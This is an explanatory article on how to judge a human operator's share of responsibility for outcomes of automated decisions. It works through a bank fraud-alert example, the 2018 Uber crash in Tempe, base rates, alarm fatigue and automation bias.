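# How much responsibility a human operator bears for the outcome of an automated decision

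## What is being judged when a person and a machine decide together

Banks, hospitals, transport companies and armed forces use automated systems that sort cases, recommend actions or carry them out. Often a person, the operator, works alongside the system and may accept, change or stop what it proposes. When a joint decision ends in harm, an investigator, an employer or a court has to judge how much of the harm was the operator's doing. They can draw on law and philosophy for the kinds of responsibility an operator might bear, and on engineering for ways to measure the operator's contribution to the decision.

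In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS reported losses of more than $2 billion from one trader's unauthorised dealing. An inquiry later found that the bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its own risk systems, and the chief executive and the co-heads of the equities team resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023) open *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* with this case and ask whether people should always have to resign after disregarding a warning that proved right. They doubt it, partly because anti-fraud systems produce many false alerts. A fair answer would depend on how often the UBS systems had given false alerts, what else the managers knew, and what they could have stopped.

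### The running case

In a simpler case, a bank refers certain payments to a reviewer, and 20% of them are fraudulent. An alert system scores each payment and either raises an alert or does not. The reviewer sees that result along with her own evidence, such as a call to the customer, and makes the final decision to block or release the payment. A correct decision earns the bank 10 points, blocking an honest payment loses 10, and releasing a fraudulent one loses 20. The points represent whatever the bank cares about, including its customers' trust.

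The system raises an alert on a payment. The reviewer has strong evidence of her own that the payment is legitimate, so she overrides the alert and releases the payment, which turns out to be fraudulent.

The numbers come from Douer and Meyer's worked example about an unnamed classifier, and the bank setting is an illustration. They also assume that the operator knows the system's error rates, and that the operator and the system observe unrelated features of each case. The second assumption would not hold for a reviewer who mostly rereads data the system has already scored.

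### Sensitivity, threshold and base rate

The example uses signal detection theory, a standard account of how people and devices tell two kinds of case apart when the evidence overlaps. Fraudulent payments look more suspicious than honest ones on average, but some frauds look clean and some honest payments look suspicious. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a person or system separates the two kinds. It is the distance between the average fraudulent payment and the average honest one in standard deviations, so a d′ of zero means no separation. The alert system has a d′ of 2.0 and the reviewer has a d′ of 1.5. On the reviewer's scale, honest payments average 0 and fraudulent ones average 1.5. The payment she released scored −1.5, which is unusually clean even for an honest payment.

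The threshold is how strong the evidence must be before a person or a system acts on it. Here the points determine the best threshold. Blocking a fraudulent payment leaves the bank 30 points better off than releasing it, and releasing an honest payment leaves it 20 points better off than blocking it. Blocking is therefore the better choice when the probability of fraud exceeds 20/(20 + 30), or 40%. Only 20% of the payments under review are fraudulent (the base rate), so to justify blocking, the evidence must be about 2.7 times as likely to come from a fraudulent payment as from an honest one. The alert system uses that threshold.

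Four results are possible. The last column of the table shows figures for 1,000 referred payments, calculated from the published settings and assuming the bank blocked every payment with an alert and released the rest.

| Result | Payment | Action | Points | Number in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Fraudulent | Blocked | +10 | 139 |
| Miss | Fraudulent | Released | −20 | 61 |
| False alarm | Honest | Blocked | −10 | 54 |
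| Correct release | Honest | Released | +10 | 746 |

Of 193 alerts, 139 (about 72%) would point to real fraud and 54 to honest payments. About one in thirteen payments without an alert would still be fraudulent. The reviewer, working alone from the same points, would catch 108 of the 200 frauds and block 64 honest payments, so she would do worse than the alerts on both counts.

Changing a system's threshold does not change its sensitivity, though the two are easily confused. If the bank lowered the threshold to the midpoint between the two averages, the system would catch 168 frauds instead of 139, but it would also flag 127 honest payments instead of 54. It would be no better at telling fraud from honest payments. An investigator who hears only that a system "catches 84% of fraud" therefore learns little about it.

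### Four kinds of responsibility

People who ask whether the reviewer was responsible may mean different things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four senses of the word, taken from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. This list is not definitive, and Vincent's *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* distinguishes six, but four are enough for the reviewer's case.

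Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. The reviewer's duties are to examine referred payments, stop the frauds and let the honest payments through, and she had them before this payment arrived. Cane, writing in 2016 about public institutions, argues that role responsibility there depends on authority and power rather than on a person's physical and mental capacities. A bank seems similar, since the reviewer has her duties because the bank gave her the job. Whether anyone could do that job is a separate question. Porter and colleagues hold that a duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. A reviewer who must both telephone every doubtful customer and clear sixty payments an hour has a role that fails at least the last of these conditions.

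Causal responsibility is the contribution a person's conduct made to what happened. Porter and colleagues treat it as a yes-or-no matter. On the test they adopt, something is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that together suffice for the result. The reviewer's release easily meets this test, as do the fraudster's order and the bank's choice to let her decision stand without a second check. Because so many things count as causes, a review board cannot use the test to determine *how much* of the result was the reviewer's doing, which is why Douer and Meyer measure causal responsibility by degree.

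The law has both all-or-nothing and proportional rules. Under the general rule of tort, the branch of law that compensates people for wrongs, a claimant recovers full damages if the alleged cause is shown to be more likely than not, and otherwise nothing. Comparative responsibility instead divides the damages among the parties in proportion to their contributions to the harm.

Legal liability means being open to punishment or to a claim for compensation. If the customer who lost the money sued the reviewer for negligence in a common-law country such as England or the United States, the customer would have to show that the reviewer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss within the scope of that duty. Even then the bank might pay, because an employer can be liable for an employee's wrongs. A claim under the customer's contract with the bank would ordinarily not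 reach the reviewer. Liability therefore depends on legal relationships as well as on what each party contributed, and it can fall heavily on the person closest to the outcome. Porter and colleagues discuss a 2018 case in Arizona, where an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg. They accept that the driver was negligent, but they object that she alone carried criminal liability when the engineering failures were well documented.

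To be blameworthy, or a fitting target of blame, a person must do more than help cause an outcome. Blameworthiness also depends on what she could control, what she could have known, and whether she fell short of a standard she ought to have met. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) describes an intermediate step between causing harm and being to blame for it. Someone who drives into a neighbour's parked car must answer for the damage, and the neighbour may reasonably demand an explanation. If the driver swerved to avoid a child, the explanation averts blame without denying that the driver did it. Similarly, the reviewer must account for releasing the payment, but she may have a good explanation.

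The four kinds of responsibility affect one another. Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, observes that neglecting the duties of a role can make a person responsible in the other three senses for what follows, and that showing that the person was not a cause may remove both legal and moral responsibility. But one kind of responsibility does not automatically bring another. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, discuss a siege in London in which three police marksmen shot dead a man who was aiming a gun at officers. The marksmen plainly caused his death, but the inquest found that they had fired lawfully. Porter and colleagues cite NHS England guidance that tells investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" altogether, because readers take it to imply blame.

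### The action and the harm

The reviewer released a payment, and the bank lost money. The release is the implemented action, which is what the person and the system together finally did. The loss is a consequence, and it depended on whether the payment was fraudulent, which the reviewer could not determine. If the payment had been legitimate, the same release on the same evidence would have earned ten points, and nobody would have opened an inquiry.

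*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) introduced a measure of human responsibility for the implemented action, written Z. In the paper's weapons example, Z records whether the weapon engaged an object, not whether the object was a legitimate target. Douer and Meyer nevertheless often write of responsibility for "outcomes", so a hurried reader could mistake a 40% share in determining which payments a bank releases for 40% of the responsibility for its losses, which the mathematics does not support.

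It takes a further argument to show that a person responsible for an action is also responsible for the harm it causes. Many philosophers accept some version of a principle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* takes from Carolina Sartorio: a person who is responsible for an action, and knew or should have known its likely consequences, is also responsible for what it causes. Others, including Andrew Khoury, hold that people can be blameworthy only for what they will, not for what results. On Khoury's view, the fraud does not add to the reviewer's blame. A review board does not need to settle this dispute, but it should record the release and the loss as separate findings.

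### Past events and future designs

The review board looks back at one payment. Another team at the same bank might be choosing between two alert systems and want to know how much the reviewers would contribute under each. Douer and Meyer call the second question prospective and built their 2018 model for it; they added retrospective measures in 2023. Lawyers use these terms differently. In the legal writing that Lagnado and colleagues summarise, retrospective responsibility is accountability for what has happened, while prospective responsibility means duties about the future, close to role responsibility. A lawyer who refers to "prospective responsibility" may therefore mean the reviewer's duties, while an engineer may mean a forecast of her contribution.

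The two questions also need different evidence. The design team works with expected frequencies across thousands of payments. The board can also work with frequencies if the bank logged past decisions while conditions stayed steady, but for the single payment it has only one alert, one piece of the reviewer's evidence and one release. An average over many decisions does not determine the answer for that payment, because a reviewer who nearly always follows the system may still have relied almost wholly on her own evidence on the day of the fraud.

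### Why reliability, authority and conditions belong together

Douer and Meyer conclude that an operator's responsibility depends on the combined effects of the system's reliability, the operator's role and authority, and the uncertainties of the setting. An investigator cannot examine these factors separately and add up the results, as a variation on the bank case shows.

Two hypothetical reviewers use the same alert system under the same rules. Each receives an alert, has evidence of her own that is equally likely from an honest payment and from a fraud, and releases a payment that proves fraudulent. The only difference is that fraud makes up 20% of the payments in one queue and 2% in the other. In the first queue, an alert means a 72% chance of fraud, far above the 40% at which blocking becomes the better choice, so the release looks like a mistake. In the second, the same alert means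 a chance of about 17%, so releasing the payment was the better choice. The system's hit and false-alarm rates are identical in both queues, so a report on the system alone could not distinguish the two reviewers' decisions.

Authority can also change the verdict. Suppose the first reviewer had only a few seconds before the payment went through by default. She had formal authority, because the rules and the screen allowed her to block it, but she may have lacked the effective ability to override, meaning the time, information and means to use that authority. The release would still be a mistake, but it is much less clear that it would be her mistake. People who judge such cases appear to respond to this factor, since in *Don't blame me* (2026) ratings of an overseer's moral responsibility varied with the number of actions open to the overseer. Douer and Meyer point out that even an operator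 who is free to override every decision may have little effect on the pattern of results, because of chance factors in the system or the environment.

### The order of the judgement

Porter and colleagues analyse an imagined collision at sea by starting with causes and then adding roles, liability and moral responsibility, though they allow that an inquiry could start from roles. Roles and authority are the better starting point for working out an operator's share, because no one can calculate what she contributed without knowing which actions were open to her. The investigator then needs to know how reliable the system was in the conditions it actually met. These facts allow the investigator to calculate the operator's average causal share over many decisions. For the decision that ended badly, the investigator can then ask how much weight the operator's own evidence deserved and how reasonable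 her choice was, and check the result with counterfactual tests, which ask what would have happened had she acted otherwise. An investigator needs all of these findings before deciding what the share implies about blame, comparing that answer with the verdicts observers and juries tend to reach, and choosing a design that gives the next operator a role she can carry out.

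## Establish what the operator was able to do

The investigator starts by establishing what the reviewer could do when the payment reached her screen. Six questions help distinguish her formal authority to override the decision from her practical ability to do so.

1. What did the bank assign her to do? Job descriptions and shift instructions show this, including any duties that competed for her attention.
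2. What did the rules permit? A procedure might require a manager's signature before she releases a large payment that has an alert.
3. What did the interface permit? The rules may let her block any payment while the screen offers a button only for payments with alerts.
4. Did she have time? The logs show when the payment appeared, when the deadline expired and how many other payments were waiting.
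5. Did she have evidence that did not come from the system?
6. Would an override have taken effect? A block entered after the money has left for another bank stops nothing.

Whether the operator had enough time often depends on workload. At sixty payments an hour, the reviewer has one minute for each, so a four-minute call to a customer also uses up the time for three other payments. She may be able to call about any one payment, but not about most of them.

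Independent evidence is harder to establish, because everything on the reviewer's screen may have come from the system. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, suggest a usable test, which is whether the person could in principle have formed the same judgement by other means. A judgement based on a call to the customer passes, but one based on a list of the features behind the system's score probably does not, and overriding an alert on that basis alone would be close to guessing. Baum and Laux treat independence as a matter of degree, and describe an intensive care clinician whose sense of when a patient is in danger has come, over time, from the warning system she is supposed to check. A reviewer who has handled alerts for years may be in a similar position even when she calls the customer herself.

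### Four arrangements of authority

The rules and the interface together usually produce one of four arrangements. The table applies each one to the reviewer's case, an alert on a payment she believed was legitimate.

| Arrangement | If the reviewer does nothing | What she can change | The fraudulent payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full choice | The payment waits | She can block or release any payment | She released it against the alert |
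| Veto only | The system blocks payments with alerts and releases the rest | She can cancel a block but not add one | She cancelled the block |
| Monitoring with intervention | The system's choice takes effect after a short delay | She can reverse either choice before the delay ends | She stepped in before the block took effect |
| No override | The system's choice takes effect | Nothing | The block stands and the fraud fails |

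In the original case, the operator has full choice. If she had only a veto, the release would still be her act, but she would influence only the 193 payments in 1,000 that produce alerts. The rest, including 61 frauds, would go out whatever she thought of them. If the inquiry concerned one of those 61, her opinion of the payment would have played no part in its release. With no override, she would have no causal share in any action carried out, although the bank may still list her as the responsible reviewer.

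One job can contain several arrangements. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route unless the driver objects. The investigator should therefore classify the decision that ended badly, not the whole job.

People can also exercise authority before the system runs. Automatic emergency braking happens too fast for a driver to intervene, but the driver may be able to set its sensitivity. Similarly, a reviewer with no power over individual payments might have chosen the alert threshold last month. This earlier control matters more with AI agents, which carry out long sequences of actions by themselves. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour. Approving each item would defeat the purpose of using the agent.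 The paper proposes that the user set rules and conditions for referral beforehand, inspect the logs afterwards and revise the rules. An investigator should ask who could set the limits and whether that person had a real opportunity to revise them.

### In the loop and on the loop

Policy documents more often use the terms "human in the loop", where an action needs the person's approval, and "human on the loop", where the action proceeds unless the person stops it. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch that stops a running process. The reviewer with full choice is in the loop, while the reviewer who monitors and the one with only a veto are on the loop.

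Douer and Meyer argued in their ResQu paper, published in final form in 2020, that requiring an operator's approval and giving her a veto can result in the same causal share for her. In one version of their weapons example, the weapon engages a target only if the operator authorises it, and in the other it engages unless she aborts. In both versions she can also order an engagement that the system did not recommend. Her choice therefore determines the result in both, and they differ only in whether she must act to get the result she wants. The average causal share measures how much of the variation in implemented actions the system's outputs leave unexplained. It does not depend on whether the operator had to act, so she receives the same share if she makes the same choices.

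The argument is sound given its assumptions, but it applies only if the operator always decides in time. Douer and Meyer say that their model ignores time, and they leave timing to later work.

Two hypothetical banks use the alert system from the running case and release every payment without an alert. When a payment has an alert, the first bank blocks it only if its reviewer approves the block before a deadline. The second blocks it unless its reviewer cancels the block. Each reviewer agrees with every alert she examines. With unlimited time, the two banks would block the same payments, but when time runs short, the first releases the payments its reviewer hasn't examined, while the second blocks them.

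If each reviewer reaches only half of the 193 alerts, at random, before the deadline, the first bank releases about 97 unreviewed payments, including about 70 frauds. The second bank blocks all 97, which stops those frauds but also holds up 27 honest payments. The two reviewers behaved identically, but only at the first bank did failing to act release the money.

Their causal shares also differ. Douer and Meyer's formula gives the second reviewer a share of zero because the alerts fully predict what her bank did. It gives the first reviewer about 42%, although she never disagreed with the system. The alerts don't fully predict which payments her bank blocked, and the formula assigns the unexplained part to the human. Here, that part comes from a backlog. Anyone who calculates a share from real logs should first separate the reviewer's decisions from the deadlines she missed.

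Passivity causes trouble both for operators who approve decisions and for those who monitor them. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approval turns into rubber-stamping when volumes are high, and monitoring relies on vigilance that fades. Baum and colleagues also describe monitors whose attention drifts and who get used to anomalies. Baum and Laux add that monitors must stay alert without taking part in the work, which would help keep them engaged.

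These failures leave different records. A rubber-stamped approval appears in the log as if it were a considered decision. A monitor who studied a payment and chose to leave it alone looks the same in the log as one who was reading her messages, since neither took any action. In the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, a camera inside the car recorded whether the operator was watching the road.

### The Tempe crash

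On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself along a road in Tempe at about 45 miles per hour, with one operator in the driver's seat. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

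| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but holds back from braking for one second, with no alert | Still looking down |
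| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control as she steers | Begins to steer left |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it also discarded its record of her movement, so it could not predict her path. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and it relied on the operator during that second.

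Uber had assigned the operator to watch the road and the system, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She also had to log unusual events on a tablet. Uber's policy banned phone use. She was on the loop and had wide formal authority, because she could take control at once by touching the brake, the accelerator or the wheel.

What she could do in practice depended on where she was looking. Streetlights lit the road, and nothing blocked her view. The NTSB acknowledged that even an attentive driver might have missed Herzberg at first, because the car was still leaving a curve. The car entered the straight section 3.9 seconds before impact, and from 44 miles per hour it needed 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin a response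 that prevented the crash. The operator could also brake harder than Uber allowed the driving system to, so an override would have worked.

An operator who waited for the car to warn her would have had almost no chance of avoiding the crash, because the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact and the car covered about 12 feet in that time. The Volvo's factory-fitted warning system might have given her longer, but Uber had designed the car to switch it off whenever the automated system was driving. In Volvo's simulation, that warning came 2.5 seconds before impact, but this assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the real warning could have come later.

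Uber's decisions also made it less likely that she would be watching. Until the autumn of 2017, its test cars carried two people, one to supervise the driving and one to log events. Uber then gave both tasks to one operator, which let it put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people per car. Uber filmed its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked hers before the crash. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Research cited by the NTSB suggests that people become worse at noticing a system's failures when it rarely fails, so a long run of uneventful trips would tend to make her less watchful.

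Her conduct was still more than a lapse of attention. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB described one earlier glance of 26.5 seconds as deliberate, but also called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the poor monitoring that develops when people trust a system. Both descriptions can be true, because she broke a clear rule in a job that Uber had arranged so that breaking it was easy and rarely had consequences.

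The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency does not assign fault, so "probable cause" is not a finding of blame. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. They charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

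### Duties without power and blame without control

The responsibility-authority double bind helps to interpret such cases. Douer and Meyer take the idea from David Woods, an engineer who studies how people work with machines. A person is in this bind when her employer gives her a duty but withholds the authority to control what leads to the outcome. The reviewer with only a veto is in this bind if her job includes stopping fraud, because she cannot stop the 61 frauds that produce no alert and fails in her duty each time one goes through.

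The bind needs a different remedy from an opaque or badly designed system, though the two problems are easy to confuse. Even an operator with full authority can fail when the system is opaque or badly designed. More authority would help the reviewer with a veto, but it would not have helped the Tempe operator, who could already take control at any moment. She needed an earlier warning, and perhaps a second person in the car.

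The other idea is the "moral crumple zone", a term from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In Elish's analogy, the human operator takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Douer and Meyer connect this to engineers' common habit of keeping a person in the loop to handle unexpected events, even when that person may be unable to handle them. The operator then carries the moral and legal responsibility.

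Tempe partly fits this description, since only the operator faced criminal punishment. But a moral crumple zone also requires an operator with little control, and the NTSB's evidence indicates that she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. The case is better evidence that penalties can fall unevenly than of an operator being punished for something she could not have stopped.

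### How inquiries misjudge control

An inquiry can go wrong by treating a job description as proof of control. For example, a bank may describe a reviewer's job as "Reviews all flagged payments and prevents fraud." This records what the bank expected, but not whether the software let her add a block or whether she had a minute or an hour for each payment. An inquiry that relies on the description alone may find her responsible for frauds she could not have prevented, and the bank will then have no reason to change the software.

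The inquiry should also disregard an override button that nobody could have used in time. Suppose the bank's system releases a payment three seconds after it appears, but the reviewer needs twenty seconds to read the file. A demonstration in a meeting room would show only that the button works. To test whether the reviewer could have stopped the payment, the inquiry should rerun the original case at its original speed, with the same queue and only the information she had.

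A late warning does not prove that the operator was helpless. An inquiry should measure the available time both from the system's first warning and from the moment an attentive person doing the assigned job could first have noticed the danger. In Tempe the warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, far too late to use, but an attentive operator could have noticed the danger roughly 3.9 seconds before impact. The shorter time reflects Uber's design, and the longer one bears on the operator's conduct, provided that she could reasonably have kept up the attention the job required.

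## Establish how reliable the system was in the conditions it met

According to the bank's documents, the alert system catches 69% of frauds and raises false alarms on 7% of honest payments. When the alert appeared, the reviewer needed a different figure, the probability that a payment with an alert was fraudulent. Statisticians call this the predictive value of an alert.

### What an alert is worth

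Bayes' rule gives the predictive value. The investigator takes the share of all payments that are fraudulent and produce an alert, then divides it by the share of all payments that produce an alert for any reason. When 20% of payments are fraudulent, the sum is:

P(fraud, given an alert) = (0.20 × 0.69) / (0.20 × 0.69 + 0.80 × 0.07) ≈ 0.71

The unrounded rates give 72%, as before. If the bank used the same system, with the same threshold, on a queue where only 1% of payments are fraudulent, the result would be very different:

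P(fraud, given an alert) = (0.01 × 0.69) / (0.01 × 0.69 + 0.99 × 0.07) ≈ 0.09

An alert is about ten times as likely on a fraudulent payment as on an honest one (0.69/0.07), so it multiplies the odds of fraud by about ten. In the first queue, the odds rise from 1:4 to about 10:4. In the second, they rise from 1:99 to about 10:99, so fraud is still unlikely.

The table applies the unrounded rates to 10,000 payments. Overall accuracy is the share of all payments that the system classifies correctly.

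| Fraudulent payments | Alerts on frauds | Alerts on honest payments | Alerts that are right | Overall accuracy | Accuracy if the system never raised an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,390 | 544 | 72% | 88% | 80% |
| 5% | 347 | 647 | 35% | 92% | 95% |
| 1% | 69 | 674 | 9% | 93% | 99% |

When honest payments make up more of the queue, overall accuracy rises because the system clears most of them, but a larger share of its alerts are false. An inquiry would therefore be seriously mistaken to conclude from 93% overall accuracy that the reviewer should have obeyed the alert. Blocking a payment is justified when the probability of fraud is above 40%, and an alert alone brings it above that level only if more than about 6% of the payments in the queue are fraudulent.

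The bank could raise the threshold for the 1% queue. With the best threshold for that base rate, about 58% of alerts would be right, but the system would catch only 14% of frauds.

Neglecting the base rate like this is called the base-rate fallacy. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a main cause of the false alarms that burden cybersecurity analysts. The paper cites measurements from one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. If a second system as accurate as the bank's screened those alerts, only about one in a thousand of the alerts it passed on would be real.

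An alert with a low predictive value can still be useful. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* simulated alarms for patients in treatment. Alarms for worsening nausea were right 28.5% of the time, when the underlying rate was 9.2%. A nurse who ignored them all would overlook patients at about three times the usual risk, though treating every alarm as certain would be wrong about seven times in ten.

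### Why the result was wrong

Some errors are unavoidable because the evidence in the two kinds of case overlaps too much for anyone to tell them apart. Under the assumptions of the running case, someone who saw both the alert system's full score and the reviewer's own evidence, and weighed them perfectly, would still miss about 39 of the 200 frauds in every 1,000 payments and block about 40 of the 800 honest ones. To estimate this limit, an investigator needs past payments with confirmed outcomes and the evidence available when each decision was made. Experts who do not know the outcomes can then judge the same files. If they also release the payment under inquiry, its evidence was probably misleading, and neither the system nor the reviewer was necessarily at fault.

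In a system error, the system does worse than its evidence allows, as the Uber car in Tempe did when it discarded its record of Herzberg's movement. To find such errors, investigators need the software version, the threshold in use, the data the system received, and its timestamped output. They can then replay the case on the same version and on a corrected one.

The timing of an alarm matters because a correct alarm can come too late to be useful. *The prophet's rite of passage* gives the example of a system that predicts a cardiac arrest 20 seconds in advance and calls an ambulance. A standard accuracy test would count that prediction as a success, though no ambulance could arrive in time for the warning to help.

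If a system writes advice, the record should include any sources it showed the operator. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a language model that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Physicians rated whether each source supported CORA's answer. When most raters found at least one supporting source, the answer was correct 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they found none. The sources therefore helped indicate how reliable a particular answer was, which average accuracy alone would not show.

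The remaining possibility is drift, meaning that conditions now differ from those in which the system was tested. The base rate or the cases themselves may have changed. Suppose fraudsters learn to imitate ordinary customers, so that the average fraud scores 1.0 on the system's scale instead of 2.0. If the threshold stays the same, the system catches about 62 frauds in every 1,000 payments instead of 139, and still raises 54 false alarms. The number of alerts falls from about 193 to about 117, so a manager who only counts alerts might conclude that fraud was declining.

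The bank would notice the change if it regularly investigated a random sample of payments without alerts, since the share of frauds among them would double from about one in thirteen to about one in six. An investigator should ask for such samples, with dates, from before and after the event. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* describes a related check, in which the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) compared its fraud model for benefit advances with a randomised control group and found the model around three times as effective at identifying fraud risk. That is good evidence that the model worked in use, but the ratio doesn't give the predictive value, which would be only 6% if 2% of the control cases were fraudulent.

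Drift also limits the calculation of an operator's share of responsibility. Douer and Meyer warn that their average measure assumes stable conditions and recommend using it only for stable periods. Where that is impossible, they suggest varying the inputs to see how much the result changes.

### Test results and field results

A good trial result is weak evidence of how a system will perform years later in a larger population. According to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), the DWP justified applying an algorithm to all Housing Benefit claimants by citing a pilot in which two out of three "high risk" cases involved a wrong payment. According to official figures reported in The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), about two-thirds of the claims flagged over three years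 of use turned out to be legitimate, so the share of correct flags had fallen from about 67% to about 33%.

That is a fourfold fall in the odds that a flag was correct, from 2:1 to 1:2. A less accurate model could produce this fall, but so could an equally good model applied to claimants among whom errors were rarer. The two percentages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, a caseworker who relied on the pilot figure would have given each flag far too much weight.

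Published tests may also leave out difficult cases. CORA running on GPT-5 correctly answered 93.0% of the 2,207 multiple-choice questions, out of 4,855, for which it classified the evidence it had found as sufficient. Chanda and colleagues restricted the comparison to these questions, which was a fair way to compare CORA with the same model without retrieval. But the figure would be a poor estimate of how often a doctor who asked CORA every question would get a right answer.

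Ndichu and colleagues found a similar gap in their survey of the field, where only a small part of the 87 core studies offered evidence from working security centres. They recommend training alert-filtering tools on earlier data, testing them on later data and reporting how performance declines over time. An investigator could ask a supplier for that report.

### What the operator could know

The assumption that the operator knows the system's error rates may be wrong. The bank may have told its reviewers only that the system catches 69% of fraud, and they cannot tell from that figure alone how likely an alert is to be fraud. The investigator should look at what the bank told the reviewer on screen, in the manual and in training, and when. Whether her ignorance excuses her is a separate question.

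Telling operators how reliable a system is can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a reliability rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it does not establish that benchmark accuracy would help by itself, since only the case ratings could warn physicians about a particular recommendation.

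Operators also learn how reliable a system is from experience, if they find out how their cases ended. A bank reviewer will probably hear about a fraudulent payment she released, because the customer will complain. If she blocks an honest payment and the customer pays some other way, she may never learn of her mistake. Her experience would then make the alerts seem more reliable than they are.

When reviewers get good feedback on whether alerts were right, a short run of false alarms can be strong evidence that the system has become less reliable. If 72% of alerts are right, five alerts in a row should all be false in fewer than one run in 500. If only 9% are right, that should happen about 62% of the time. A reviewer who had just seen five false alerts would have good reason to suspect that something had changed, and the investigator should check whether she reported it and what the bank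 did.

### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue is the tendency of operators to respond less to alarms after too many false or unimportant ones. Bonafide and colleagues studied it using 210 hours of video from a children's ward and a paediatric intensive care unit, covering about 5,000 alarms. The Hospitalist reported that nurses who had more than 80 alarms needing no action in the previous two hours took more than twice as long to respond as nurses who had 29 or fewer.

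Bonafide considered fatigue the most likely explanation. But the study was observational, and a busy shift could cause both more alarms and slower responses. Other studies of hospital nurses have not always found the same link.

The study also shows why an inquiry must ask what counted as a false alarm. In intensive care, 76% of the alarms were valid, but only 13% required action. On the ward, the figures were 41% and 1%. A manufacturer could truthfully report the share of valid alarms even though few of the alarms nurses heard required action. *From perception to response*, a review of wearable patient monitors, therefore recommends publishing a predictive value with its numerator, its denominator and the method used to decide which alerts were true.

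False alarms can reduce the benefit of a system that misses almost nothing. *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* followed about 3,000 colonoscopy patients. Both systems detected every lesion in standalone tests, but only the one with the lower false-positive rate (0.6%) significantly improved doctors' detection of adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. These results compare each system with unaided doctors, so they are weaker evidence about the difference between the two systems.

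People do not always adjust their trust to a system's reliability. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports an experiment with false alarms in which participants ignored warnings whether or not the warnings were mostly reliable. Several earlier simulator studies, however, found that drivers' responses did depend on reliability.

An investigator should distinguish fatigue from justified doubt. In the queue with 1% fraud, nine in ten alerts are false, so a reviewer who checked flagged payments and released most of them would be acting sensibly. Fatigue would appear in the logs as shorter checks or slower responses after runs of false alarms, including on payments where her own evidence pointed to fraud. The override in the running case is not by itself evidence of fatigue, because the reviewer had strong evidence that the payment was legitimate.

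### Automation bias

Automation bias is undue deference to a system's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of it in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

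Physicians offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered flawed ones. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, so the effect on those who read the advice may have been larger. Training did not fully protect the physicians from the flawed recommendations.

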